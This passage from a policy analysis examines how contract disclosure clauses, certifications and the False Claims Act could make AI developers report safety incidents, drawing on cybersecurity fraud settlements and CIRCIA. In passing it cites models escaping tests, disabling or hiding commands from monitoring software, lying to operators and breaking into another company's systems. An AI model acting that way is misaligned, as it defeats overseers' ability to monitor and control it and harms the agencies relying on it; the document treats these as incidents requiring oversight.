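A disclosure clause could similarly require a developer to credit the agency $5,000 for each day a report is late. A developer that hid an incident for 100 days past the deadline would owe $500,000, and by hiding the incident it would also be hiding the debt. The credit should be automatic, because if officials could choose whether to charge it, it would resemble the EPA's unassessed penalty. The amount should also be a reasonable estimate of what a late report costs the agency, since courts refuse to enforce contract terms that merely punish. A $5,000 daily credit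 might be defensible in a large order but would look like punishment in a $1 agreement.

An agency could also list incident reports as priced items in the contract. It would then have a stronger argument that a developer who withheld a report was keeping something the government had paid for, though that argument is less certain than one based on a fixed credit.

### Drafting a certification

A periodic certification would help with several elements at once. The following wording is illustrative:

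> With each invoice, or every month if the Developer does not bill the agency directly, a senior executive of the Developer shall sign this statement: "I have asked the heads of security, safety and testing whether any event or finding required a report since the last statement. The Developer has submitted every report that was due, except those listed here." The agency will withhold payment while a report or statement is overdue.

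The statement describes the past, so it avoids the problem with Detroit's promise. If it is untrue, the government does not need to show that a line about tokens was a half-truth. By asking questions, the executive also gathers facts that might otherwise stay with different employees. An executive who suspects an incident and signs without asking could be deliberately ignorant. If a department head lies in response to the executive's questions, the lie is better evidence of fraud than silence would be.

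The space for exceptions lets the executive sign honestly. A developer still investigating an unclear event can list it there, and the agency can decide what to do.

The last sentence of the wording supports materiality, but only if contracting officers enforce it. Agencies should record every payment they withhold, model they suspend and price they reduce because of a missed report. The suspension power in the GSA clause already gives them one way to build that record.

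When an agency buys through a reseller, the developer should send its own statement to the agency along with the reseller's invoice, because the reseller cannot vouch for what happened in the developer's laboratory. The Act also covers false statements that are material to someone else's false claim, so the developer could still be liable even though the reseller submits the invoice.

Requiring certifications has drawbacks. Federal law allows new certification requirements in procurement regulations only if a statute requires them or senior officials approve a written justification, so a drafter would need that approval for a standard clause. Executives may also respond by listing every minor anomaly. Quarterly certification would reduce paperwork but give the government weaker evidence about invoices sent in between.

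### What concealment could cost

A company that violates the Act owes triple the government's loss, plus between $14,308 and $28,619 for each violation, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment*. These amounts date from July 2025. The White House budget office canceled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding left it without the necessary inflation figures, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

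The government's loss depends on the value of what the agency received. Under a full-price theory, the service was worthless, so the government lost everything it paid. Under a reduced-value theory, it lost the difference in value between what it was promised and what it got. In the SAIC case, which involved hidden conflicts of interest in work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the appeals court held that a jury has to account for the value of the work the government received.

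The table assumes that the developer sent every invoice after it began hiding the incident, and that each invoice counts as one violation. The 10% reduction in value is only an illustration. The totals include penalties.

| Agreement | Invoices | Penalties alone | Total under full-price theory | Total if the service was worth 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 agreement | One for $1 | $14,308 to $28,619 | $14,311 to $28,622 | About the same as the penalties |
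| Usage-priced agreement | 12 monthly, $500,000 each | $171,696 to $343,428 | $18.2 million to $18.3 million | $2.0 million to $2.1 million |
| $200 million defense agreement, fully spent | 20 of $10 million each | $286,160 to $572,380 | $600.3 million to $600.6 million | $60.3 million to $60.6 million |
| The same agreement with $2 million spent | Four of $500,000 each | $57,232 to $114,476 | $6.06 million to $6.11 million | $0.66 million to $0.71 million |

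The last row is more realistic than the one above it because it is close to what the Pentagon had actually committed to OpenAI as of March 2026.

The reduced-value theory is also more realistic for most AI contracts. An agency whose staff used a chatbot every day would have trouble proving that the chatbot was worthless. The government might prove a smaller loss, based on the cost of extra monitoring or the discount it would have demanded if it had known what the developer concealed. The full-price theory would fit better if the agency had bought a model specifically to work under monitoring that the model then disabled.

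The government's loss from stolen weights is harder to value because the agency's copy may work exactly as before. If the government cannot prove a loss, it can still collect penalties, but they would be small for a frontier developer. Penalties are charged per claim, so they can be larger in health care, where a company may submit thousands of small claims. In one March 2026 judgment that Gibson Dunn describes, a salesman owed $14.7 million in penalties on top of $16.3 million in triple damages. AI vendors usually send fewer, larger invoices.

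A court may lower triple damages to double if a company reports its own violation and cooperates fully. The company must give investigators everything it knows within 30 days of learning about the violation, before any legal action begins and before it knows of an investigation.

If the developer in the usage-priced example confesses after its first false invoice, double damages under the full-price theory would be $1 million on a $500,000 invoice, compared with $18 million in triple damages after a year of concealment. Most of that difference comes from stopping the false invoices rather than from the lower multiplier. A developer that reports the incident late but before its next invoice has broken the contract, though it may not have submitted a false claim.

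Most companies settle, which usually costs less than losing at trial. The Justice Department gives credit for cooperation and has traditionally left penalties out of settlements. But in April 2026, a technology company agreed to pay about $17.1 million, including penalties, over alleged discrimination in its employment programs, according to Gibson Dunn.

### How relators sue and are paid

The government can bring these cases itself, but it often depends on relators. Blank Rome reports that relators' lawsuits produced about $5.3 billion of False Claims Act recoveries in fiscal year 2025. That includes $2.3 billion from cases the Justice Department had declined to join.

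A relator files the lawsuit under seal, so the developer does not learn about it at first. The Justice Department has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case, although courts often give it much longer. If it declines, the relator can usually continue alone. Relators receive 15% to 25% of the recovery when the government takes over and 25% to 30% when it does not.

In the usage-priced example, a relator whose case the government joined would receive about $2.7 million to $4.6 million under the full-price theory, or roughly $300,000 to $540,000 under the reduced-value theory. Under a $1 agreement, the relator would receive at most a few thousand dollars, so few lawyers would take the case.

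Relators filed nearly 1,300 cases in fiscal year 2025, but that total is a poor guide to how many would come from AI companies. Data miners, who search public data for signs of fraud, have filed more than 45% of new cases since fiscal year 2024 (Gibson Dunn, citing Justice Department figures). They would be unlikely to find an incident that a developer had kept secret. An AI case would probably need an employee who saw the incident, knew about the disclosure clause and could link both to an invoice.

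The Act prohibits employers from retaliating against employees who try to stop violations. But an engineer at a frontier developer may own company shares worth far more than a relator's award, and might reasonably fear for their career in a small industry. Relators also take a financial risk. In a case the Fifth Circuit decided in 2026, a relator received no share of a settlement because the government had settled different claims from the ones he brought, and the court refused to award him attorneys' fees.

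The seal can be a problem for safety because an agency might keep using a dangerous model for months while the Justice Department studies the complaint. In May 2026 the department promised to review certain benefits-fraud cases within 120 days, but an AI case would not qualify. The department should warn the affected agency as soon as a sealed complaint describes a continuing danger, even though any payments the agency makes after the warning could weaken the department's case on materiality.

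### Whether relators can keep suing

Defendants have argued that the Constitution bars Congress from authorizing private people to sue on the government's behalf. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, agreed and dismissed a Medicare fraud case that Dr. Clarissa Zafirov had brought against her employer. Mizelle reasoned that a relator is an officer of the United States and so must be appointed under the Appointments Clause.

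The Eleventh Circuit reversed her on September 1, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026) explains that an officer must hold a continuing position, and the court found that relators do not. A relator's role ends with the case, and any payment comes once and only if the case succeeds. The role is also personal, since a second relator cannot take over the first one's case.

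The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant government authority. It also sent two other arguments back to the trial court. One relies on the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the president, and the other on the Take Care Clause, which requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Under both arguments, a private person should not enforce federal law without enough presidential control.

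This objection has some force, because a relator can pursue a company after the Justice Department declines to join. But the department can ask a court to dismiss a relator's case, and relators cannot use the government's investigative resources. The Act has existed since 1863, and every federal appeals court that has ruled on a constitutional challenge to relators' suits has rejected the challenge, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

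The Supreme Court could still disagree. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2023 that there were "substantial arguments" against relators' suits, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett said the Court should consider the question in an appropriate case. In May 2026, however, the Court declined to hear a case that raised the question, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

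Two other appeals were pending in September 2026. In the Third Circuit, the drugmaker Janssen is challenging a $1.64 billion award over its marketing of HIV drugs. The court heard arguments in March and sent the case to mediation, so the parties may settle before it rules. In the Fifth Circuit, a Texas medical practice is appealing a jury's finding that it billed Medicare fraudulently. The Fifth Circuit upheld relators' suits in 2001, but two of its judges have recently called for it to reconsider. The Justice Department joined the Texas case to defend the law.

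If the challengers win, the government could still sue developers itself, and the rules on falsity, knowledge and materiality would not change. But employees would lose the right to start a case and the reward for doing so. An engineer who knew about a hidden incident could still tell the government, but only the Justice Department could decide whether to sue.

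## What False Claims Act cases over cybersecurity have shown

Cybersecurity cases are the closest test of whether the government could use the False Claims Act to punish an AI developer for hiding an incident. The contractors in these cases had agreed to follow security rules, and the government mostly relied on their word that they did.

The Justice Department announced its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative on October 6, 2021. According to the department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million to Resolve False Claims Act*, the initiative targeted companies that knowingly provided deficient cybersecurity products or services, misrepresented their security practices, or violated duties to monitor and report incidents and breaches. A developer that ignored an AI disclosure clause would be doing something very close to the last of these.

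Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said at the time that companies had "chosen silence" for too long because they wrongly believed that hiding a breach was less risky than reporting it, according to The Washington Times (2021). Mayer Brown's *Heightened Cyber False Claims Risk* (2021), a law firm alert, said the initiative would also affect parties to other transaction agreements. Those parties would include developers with direct Pentagon agreements.

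The Trump administration no longer uses the initiative's name but has kept bringing cases. Hogan Lovells (2026) counted 16 settlements worth more than $80 million by the end of 2025, and the department announced at least two more in 2026.

### How many cases involved a missed report

The table lists 13 settlements. The details come from the department's announcements and from summaries, including Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) and Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025).

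| Defendant | Year | Amount | Conduct alleged | Who started the case | Failure to report an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Health Services | 2022 | $930,000 | Did not disclose that it kept some patient records on an insecure drive, among other claims | Four relators | No |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security rules | Former cybersecurity director | In part |
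| Jelly Bean Communications Design | 2023 | $293,771 | Failed to secure a children's health insurance website | Government, after a breach notice | No |
| Penn State | 2024 | $1.25 million | Lacked required security controls | Former chief information officer of a university lab | No |
| Health Net Federal Services | 2025 | $11.2 million | Failed to scan for vulnerabilities and ignored warnings | Government | No |
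| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Lacked required controls and left a wrong security score uncorrected | Head of security | No |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a development system without required controls | Former director of engineering | No |
| Illumina | 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold gene-sequencing systems with security vulnerabilities | Former product director | No |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital | 2025 | $1.75 million | Lacked required controls and gave a foreign company access to Air Force information | The companies themselves | No |
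| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | Lacked antivirus software in a lab and submitted a false security score | Two former security staff | No |
| Swiss Automation | 2025 | $421,234 | Failed to protect technical drawings | Former quality control manager | No |
| LOGZONE | 2026 | $507,144 | Lacked required controls despite claiming a perfect security score | Government | No |
| Honeywell Aerospace | 2026 | $2,042,518 | Lacked required controls on one network | Former employee | No |

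None of these settlements appears to have been mainly about a failure to report an incident. Aerojet's comes closest, because the relator argued that the company had hidden past breaches. MORSECORP admitted that it had not made sure its email host followed the Defense Department's incident-reporting rules, but the Justice Department did not accuse the company of hiding a particular incident.

The absence is striking because contractors often report late. GAO's estimates imply that between September 2015 and the end of 2021 they filed roughly 750 cyber incident reports more than four days after discovery, although the deadline was 72 hours. Some of those companies were probably careless or confused, which is not fraud. But the department would have had plenty of late reports to investigate if it had made them a priority.

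False statements are probably easier to pursue than unreported breaches. When a contractor claims a high security score, investigators can compare that written claim with its network, but a contractor that stays silent about a breach may leave no evidence outside its own files. In January 2026 Brenna Jenny, a senior Justice Department official, said that cyber-fraud cases are "not about data breaches" but are "premised on misrepresentations", according to Mayer Brown.

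Officials still want to punish missed reports. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud*, from September 2025, quotes a Defense Department cybersecurity official calling for contractors to be held accountable when they violate duties to monitor and report incidents. But an agency that wants to use the False Claims Act against an AI developer should not rely on a reporting duty alone. If the contract also requires regular certification, a false certification would give the Justice Department the kind of case it already knows how to bring.

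### Aerojet Rocketdyne and the incomplete disclosure

In June 2014, Brian Markus became senior director for cybersecurity at Aerojet, which makes rocket engines for the Defense Department and NASA. He alleged that in July 2015 he refused to sign documents saying the company now complied with federal security rules, and that he complained to its ethics hotline. Aerojet fired him that September, and he sued in October. The Justice Department declined to join the case in 2018, so he continued alone.

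Aerojet had told its customers that it did not fully comply, but the evidence suggested that it had not told them how far short it fell. An outside audit in 2014 found that the company met five of 59 required controls, while Aerojet told the Army and other agencies that it met 10. An auditing firm also broke into its network within four hours.

The undisclosed breaches dated from 2013, when a consultant's memo described four incidents in which "huge quantities of data" left the network of Rocketdyne, a business that merged into Aerojet. Aerojet replied that the attack happened before the merger, on a network it did not fully control. But it later combined the two companies' systems, and the court saw no evidence that it had told the agencies about the breaches or acted on the consultant's recommendations.

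Aerojet argued that its security failures were not material to the government's decision to pay. The judge rejected its arguments at an early stage of the case, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Memorandum & Order Re* (2019). Three of those arguments would be useful to an AI developer.

One of Aerojet's defenses was that the government already knew about its security problems. The judge answered that a partial disclosure does not protect a company that leaves out important facts. According to FCW's *Federal contractor to pay $9M to resolve cyber-related false claims case* (2022), the original complaint alleged that Aerojet had reported attacks by state-sponsored hackers but had not mentioned that the targeted systems fell short of the minimum security rules. An AI developer could similarly report that a model had escaped from a test without mentioning that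 its usual safeguards were off.

Aerojet also pointed out that the Defense Department and NASA had kept awarding it contracts after the government began investigating. The judge considered later contracts a poor guide, because the issue was whether the misstatements mattered when agencies signed or paid under the earlier ones. That reasoning would help the government if a developer argued that incidents cannot be material because GSA signed new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic after those companies had incidents.

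Third, Aerojet argued that the agencies had bought rocket and missile-defense technology, not cybersecurity. The judge noted that a company had to meet the security rules before it could handle certain technical information, so failing to meet them could have limited the work Aerojet could do. The same reasoning would apply to an AI incident that affects whether an agency can safely let a model use its network.

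In February 2022 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California left materiality for a jury to decide (*Memorandum and Order Re*, 2022). The court reasoned that the government cannot adequately protect its information unless it knows fully whether a contractor complies. The ruling is a helpful precedent for disclosure, but it means only that a reasonable jury could have sided with Markus.

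The judge also excluded 11 of the 18 contracts Markus had listed, six because agencies awarded them after he sued and five because he had not shown that they contained the security clauses. An agency that wants to sue over a hidden AI incident should therefore be able to produce a contract that contains the disclosure clause. A general statement that vendors must follow GSA's rules may not be enough.

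Markus asked for about $19 billion, three times the total paid under the contracts. Aerojet said the government had lost nothing. The judge accepted neither figure and left damages to the jury as well. On the second day of trial, the parties settled for $9 million, less than 0.05% of what Markus had sought. He received $2.61 million of the settlement.

### MORSECORP, LOGZONE and the scores they gave themselves

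Many defense contractors must score their own compliance with NIST SP 800-171, the federal security standard, on a scale from -203 to 110. MORSECORP, a software company that worked for the Army and Air Force, gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was -142.

MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, almost a year later and three months after it received a government subpoena. The company admitted this in its settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. MORSECORP's head of security, Kevin Berich, had already sued in January 2023, as Foley (2025) reported, and he received $851,000.

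The admission makes this one of the most informative cases. MORSECORP may have believed its first score, but after July 2022 it had a written warning that the government was relying on a wrong number. An AI developer could be in the same position if it told an agency that a model had failed to produce a working cyberattack, and its researchers later discovered that their test had understated the model's ability. An AI disclosure clause should therefore require developers to correct earlier reports by a deadline, and the executive who signs the regular certification should confirm that those reports are still accurate.

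LOGZONE, which provides logistics services to the Navy, gave its own cybersecurity a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government inspectors gave it a score of -170 in February 2024, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny*. The case did not need a whistleblower because the government had itself checked the company's claim.

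The Pentagon suspended the next phase of its CMMC certification program less than a month after the LOGZONE settlement, so certification may catch fewer false scores. An AI developer's claims would be harder to check in any case, because inspectors can see whether a server has antivirus software but would need the developer's logs to learn whether a model misbehaved in the past.

### Illumina and flaws in a commercial product

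None of the 13 settlements involved an AI model. Illumina's may be the best guide to how the department would handle a case that did, because Illumina sold a flawed product, whereas most other defendants had failed to protect government information on their own systems.

Illumina makes machines that read DNA. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that from 2016 to 2023 the company sold agencies machines whose software had security vulnerabilities. It also alleged that Illumina gave its product security staff too little support and falsely claimed that the software met recognized security standards. Hogan Lovells adds that the company allegedly failed to disclose or fix a "severe" vulnerability that an outsider had found. Illumina denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid further cost and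 uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*.

The government did not have to show that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities. The settlement agreement says that Illumina's claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". If courts accept that view, a developer could be liable for hiding a way around its model's safeguards even if no agency had suffered harm.

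But the allegations included false statements about published standards. AI has fewer settled standards for what a safe model must do, so a developer that makes only vague safety claims would be harder to sue. The tests required by the sample disclosure wording would help, because the developer would have to state specific results.

### Georgia Tech and the research defense

The Georgia Tech case involved a lab that did cyber-defense research for the military. The government alleged that the lab ran no antivirus software until December 2021 and that the university submitted a security score of 98 for a "fictitious" campus-wide computer system. According to Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025), former employees said the university let researchers who brought in large contracts ignore security rules because they were "star quarterbacks."

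Most companies in these cases settle without fighting in court, but Georgia Tech asked the judge to dismiss the case against it. It argued that its lab did "fundamental research", which the security rules did not cover, and that the government had not adequately alleged falsity, knowledge or materiality. The government replied that "common sense alone" showed the rules were material, since the military was paying the lab to help defend against cyberattacks.

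A developer accused of hiding an incident with an unreleased model would probably argue similarly that the model was a research project and not part of what the agency bought. The parties in the Georgia Tech case settled before the judge ruled, so it is unclear whether this argument would succeed. The sample disclosure wording would leave less room for it because the wording expressly covers unreleased models.

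The settlement is weak evidence of who was right. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, Georgia Tech's research corporation "strictly denies" the allegations, and the government does not concede that its claims were weak. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, as of early 2026 this was the only cybersecurity case in which the department had joined a whistleblower's suit and filed its own complaint. The firm describes the department's legal theories as largely untested.

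### The people who came forward and the time it took

Relators started nine of the 13 cases, and most of them had jobs that gave them direct knowledge of the problem. The government started three others, and the remaining case began when Aero Turbine and its owner reported themselves.

These cases usually begin with an insider, but that does not show that insiders usually reveal concealment. If everyone who knows about an incident stays silent and no inspector finds it, there is no case to count.

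Swiss Automation's case shows that a whistleblower's complaint about one violation can lead to a settlement over another. The original complaint concerned export rules and did not mention the defense cybersecurity clause, according to Alston & Bird, but the settlement was about cybersecurity. Similarly, an AI developer's employee might report falsified test results and lead investigators to an incident the employee didn't know about.

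The cases are also slow. MORSECORP's took a little over two years from lawsuit to settlement, Georgia Tech's more than three, and Aerojet's almost seven. An AI developer might replace its model several times before a case like these became public. More cases are coming. A lawyer who represented the relators against Penn State and Georgia Tech told Report on Research Compliance in 2025 that her firm had more than a dozen cybersecurity cases under seal.

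Honeywell's case shows the danger of that delay. Rachel Tenney, a former employee, sued in 2022, and the case settled on September 1, 2026. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* reports that the alleged failures on one of the company's networks lasted from April 2020 to December 2023. If the allegations are true, the network was still out of compliance late in the year after Tenney told the government about it. Tenney received about $376,000. Nobody has determined that Honeywell was liable.

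### What the settlements cost

In fiscal year 2025 the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements. That was triple the previous year's amount, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), but less than 1% of the $6.8 billion the department reported for all False Claims Act cases. The $6.8 billion is somewhat inflated because, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, it includes judgments still on appeal, among them the $1.6 billion award against Janssen. Without that award, cybersecurity would still account for only about 1% of the total.

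The nine settlements averaged about $5.8 million. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $5.8 million about every 45 minutes, and the total of all nine settlements in less than seven hours.

This comparison makes the Act look somewhat weaker than it is, because damages depend on what the government lost, not on the size of the company. A developer with large federal contracts could face a much larger claim than a machine shop. But the settlements have been small even compared with the contracts. Georgia Tech paid about 3% of the more than $30 million it had received under the two contracts at issue. MORSECORP paid less than 5% of the more than $100 million that the whistleblower who sued it said it had received from government work.

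If a developer billed an agency $6 million a year and settled for a similar share of one year's payments, it would owe roughly $180,000 to $300,000. Triple damages under the full-price theory would be about $18 million. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks the small settlements suggest the government accepts that it received something of value despite the security failures.

Defending a case often costs more than settling it, according to Report on Research Compliance. Georgia Tech's settlement bars the university's research corporation from charging its legal costs to federal contracts. It also leaves the government free to suspend or debar the corporation, bring criminal charges and pursue individuals. For a developer that expects federal sales to grow, debarment would be the most serious of these risks to the company.

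Individuals may face worse consequences than their employers do. In December 2025 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of a former senior manager at a company that provided cloud services to the Army. Prosecutors allege that the manager lied about the security of the company's platform to win and keep federal work, including Army orders worth more than $29 million. Alston & Bird reports that the wire fraud charge alone carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. This is only one indictment, but it would give an AI executive a good reason to ask questions before signing a certification.

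### Whether it paid to confess

Aero Turbine, an aerospace company, and its private equity owner reported their own violations to the government. According to Shumaker, they paid about 1.5 times the government's loss instead of the usual double. On a $1.75 million settlement, that would have saved them about $580,000.

A discount of this size gives a company little incentive to report itself. Suppose it would pay 1.5 times the loss if it reported itself, or twice the loss if it stayed silent and got caught. Considering only those payments, the company does better by staying silent unless it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 75%. If it expects to pay triple damages when caught, the threshold drops to 50%. Legal costs and the risk of debarment make silence less attractive, but an AI developer that has told only a few employees about an incident might think its chance of getting caught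 is far below either threshold.

Disclosure also sometimes leads to an investigation. The Justice Department's inquiry into Jelly Bean, which ran the Florida children's insurance website, resulted from a 2021 notice telling 3.5 million people about a breach, according to SC Media. Verizon settled in 2023 after finding and disclosing vulnerabilities in a service it provided to the government. Neither case shows that the company would have done better to stay silent, and Jelly Bean had allegedly left its website vulnerable for years. But an AI developer's lawyers would probably mention both cases before advising it to report more than its contract required.

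## Receiving reports, protecting them and detecting omissions

Suppose a developer reports on a Friday evening that its model has been hiding commands from agencies' monitoring software. Someone has to read the report that night, judge how serious it is and work out which agencies use that version of the model. Those agencies then have to restrict the model and search their logs, and someone has to press the developer for the full report. When defense contractors were hacked, officials who depended on them often did not get the warning because it went to a different part of the government.

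### Choosing a recipient

No single office is well suited to all of this work.

| Recipient | Expertise | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | Knows the contract but rarely the technology | Works for the agency that wants to use the model | Can withhold payment or end the contract |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Strong on computer intrusions, weaker on biology and model behavior | Separate from most buyers | Can order civilian agencies to secure their systems |
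| Commerce Department's AI center | Strong on testing models | Reports informally to the White House | Cannot give orders to developers or agencies |
| Inspector general | Strong on fraud and audits | Strong on paper, but the president can fire most of them | Can subpoena documents but cannot stop an agency from using a model |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Strong on foreign spying and cryptography | Part of the Defense Department, a major buyer of AI | Can direct the protection of military and intelligence systems, but not civilian ones |

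The contracting officer should always learn when a report arrives, because nobody else can enforce the deadline. But an officer who mostly buys software licenses can't be expected to assess a sandbox escape, especially after hours.

An inspector general is the right recipient for evidence that a developer hid something, but not for emergency reports. The NSA can store dangerous details securely, but it has a conflict of interest. It spies on foreign communications, so it may prefer to exploit a cryptographic weakness rather than help fix it.

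CISA is probably the best place to send most first reports. It already runs an incident portal, and it could use a single directive to tell every civilian agency to restrict a model, but its reporting form would need changes. On the version released on November 9, filers indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). That list covers a model that breaks into a network but not one that lies to its operators. CISA has also been short of staff, and in September it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

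An agency would need CISA's agreement before requiring contractors to send reports there. Until then, it should have reports sent to its own security operations staff. Either way, the portal should automatically give the contracting officer the time and subject of each report. GSA could keep the list of which agencies use which models, since it negotiates many of the sales.

### What the Commerce Department's AI center can do

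The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has the most relevant expertise, but its position is the least secure. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, before taking its current name. The Commerce Department's 2025 mandate made it the industry's main government contact for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It cannot force a developer to provide a model or a test result, so a disclosure clause could give it information that developers now share only by choice.

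CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also CAISSI's acting director.

The center has also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. It still contributes to public work through partners. In October the company Scale published a chemistry-risk test developed through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

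Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Supporters think this could bring the center more influence and money. Critics worry that officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Developers might instead worry that the White House would use their reports against them in a dispute.

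A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would establish the center in law and authorize its funding. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until the center's legal status and funding are more secure, agencies should use it as a technical adviser and send it copies of reports about model behavior and capabilities, but it should not be the only office that holds them.

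### CIRCIA as a model

Congress has designed a reporting system meant to reward honesty. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and to report ransom payments within 24 hours of making them.

The duty has not taken effect because CISA must first issue a rule. It proposed one in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and Mascellino found it still pending on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

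CIRCIA's most useful feature for an AI clause is the different treatment of companies that report and companies that don't. When a company files a report:

- the public cannot obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)
- regulators cannot punish the company using information they got only from the report
- nobody can use the report as evidence in a lawsuit, or sue the company merely for filing it
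- CISA must share the information with other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours

If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report an incident, it can ask the company for information. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena and share what it learns from the subpoena with prosecutors and regulators. The 2024 proposal would also let CISA refer noncompliant companies to the officials who decide on debarment.

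Some frontier developers may fall under CIRCIA directly, since the proposed rule covered companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. But the law requires the organization that suffers an incident to report it. After the attack by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face would have been the obvious company to report it, and OpenAI might have reported only the damage to its own systems. The law doesn't cover findings of dangerous capabilities.

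### The price of each protection

CIRCIA's protections come from a statute, and a contract can reproduce only some of them.

FOIA lets anyone request federal records, but one exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that this exemption applies at least when a company keeps the information private and the government has assured the company that it will too. A disclosure clause can give that assurance, but an agency cannot create a new exemption by contract. Agencies generally notify a company before releasing its records so that it can object. CISA separately protects voluntary reports, but a report required by contract might not qualify.

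Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice when an agency ignores a warning. An agency could therefore keep developers' reports confidential but publish how many it received and how quickly it responded.

A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job, so an official holding a report marked "trade secret" on every page may be afraid to send it to another agency that uses the same model. The clause should require a short summary that the government can share freely, with any secrets in a separate attachment.

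Limits on enforcement address developers' fear that their reports will be used against them. An agency can promise not to end a contract solely because of a report, but it can't promise that the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general won't act on the report, or that an investor won't sue. A broad promise would let a developer escape the consequences of its own recklessness by reporting it. The agency should protect the report but remain free to act on the underlying facts if it can establish them another way.

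Agencies can also give credit for prompt reporting when they rate contractors' performance, since other agencies consult those ratings when choosing suppliers. This costs the government almost nothing, but it could make a developer with many incidents look better than one with few, so the agency should rate reporting separately from product safety.

The following paragraph could be added to the sample disclosure wording:

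> (g) *Use of reports.* The agency may share reports with Congress and any federal agency that uses or evaluates the Developer's models. The agency will not end the contract or lower the Developer's rating solely because of a complete report filed on time. It may still restrict a model that remains dangerous, act on facts it learns elsewhere, and use a late or false report against the Developer.

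### Who else should learn of a report

Other agencies that use the model need the warning most. An instruction such as "Turn off the model's access to email until Tuesday" is more useful to them than a 30-page analysis.

Other developers may have the same problem without knowing it. Anthropic, for example, found its own models' break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. If OpenAI had reported in late May that its models were escaping from a test, and officials had warned other developers without naming OpenAI, Anthropic might have looked almost two months earlier. Such warnings should describe the weakness and leave out anything that would help a competitor build a better model.

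FOIA's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold records from Congress. Committees could receive the most serious reports individually, in a classified setting if necessary, and totals for the rest. This would let someone outside the executive branch notice if the White House was suppressing findings.

The arguments for and against publishing individual reports are more evenly balanced. Developers now largely decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. But automatic publication would make developers more reluctant to report and could reveal weaknesses before anyone had fixed them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a summary once the developer has fixed the problem or by a set deadline, whichever comes first. Without a deadline, publication could stop, as CAISSI's did.

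### Audits and tests

None of these arrangements helps if the developer never files a report. The usual commercial terms let government auditors examine records directly connected with the contract's transactions, such as invoices. A developer could reasonably say that its research logs are something else, so the clause needs its own audit right:

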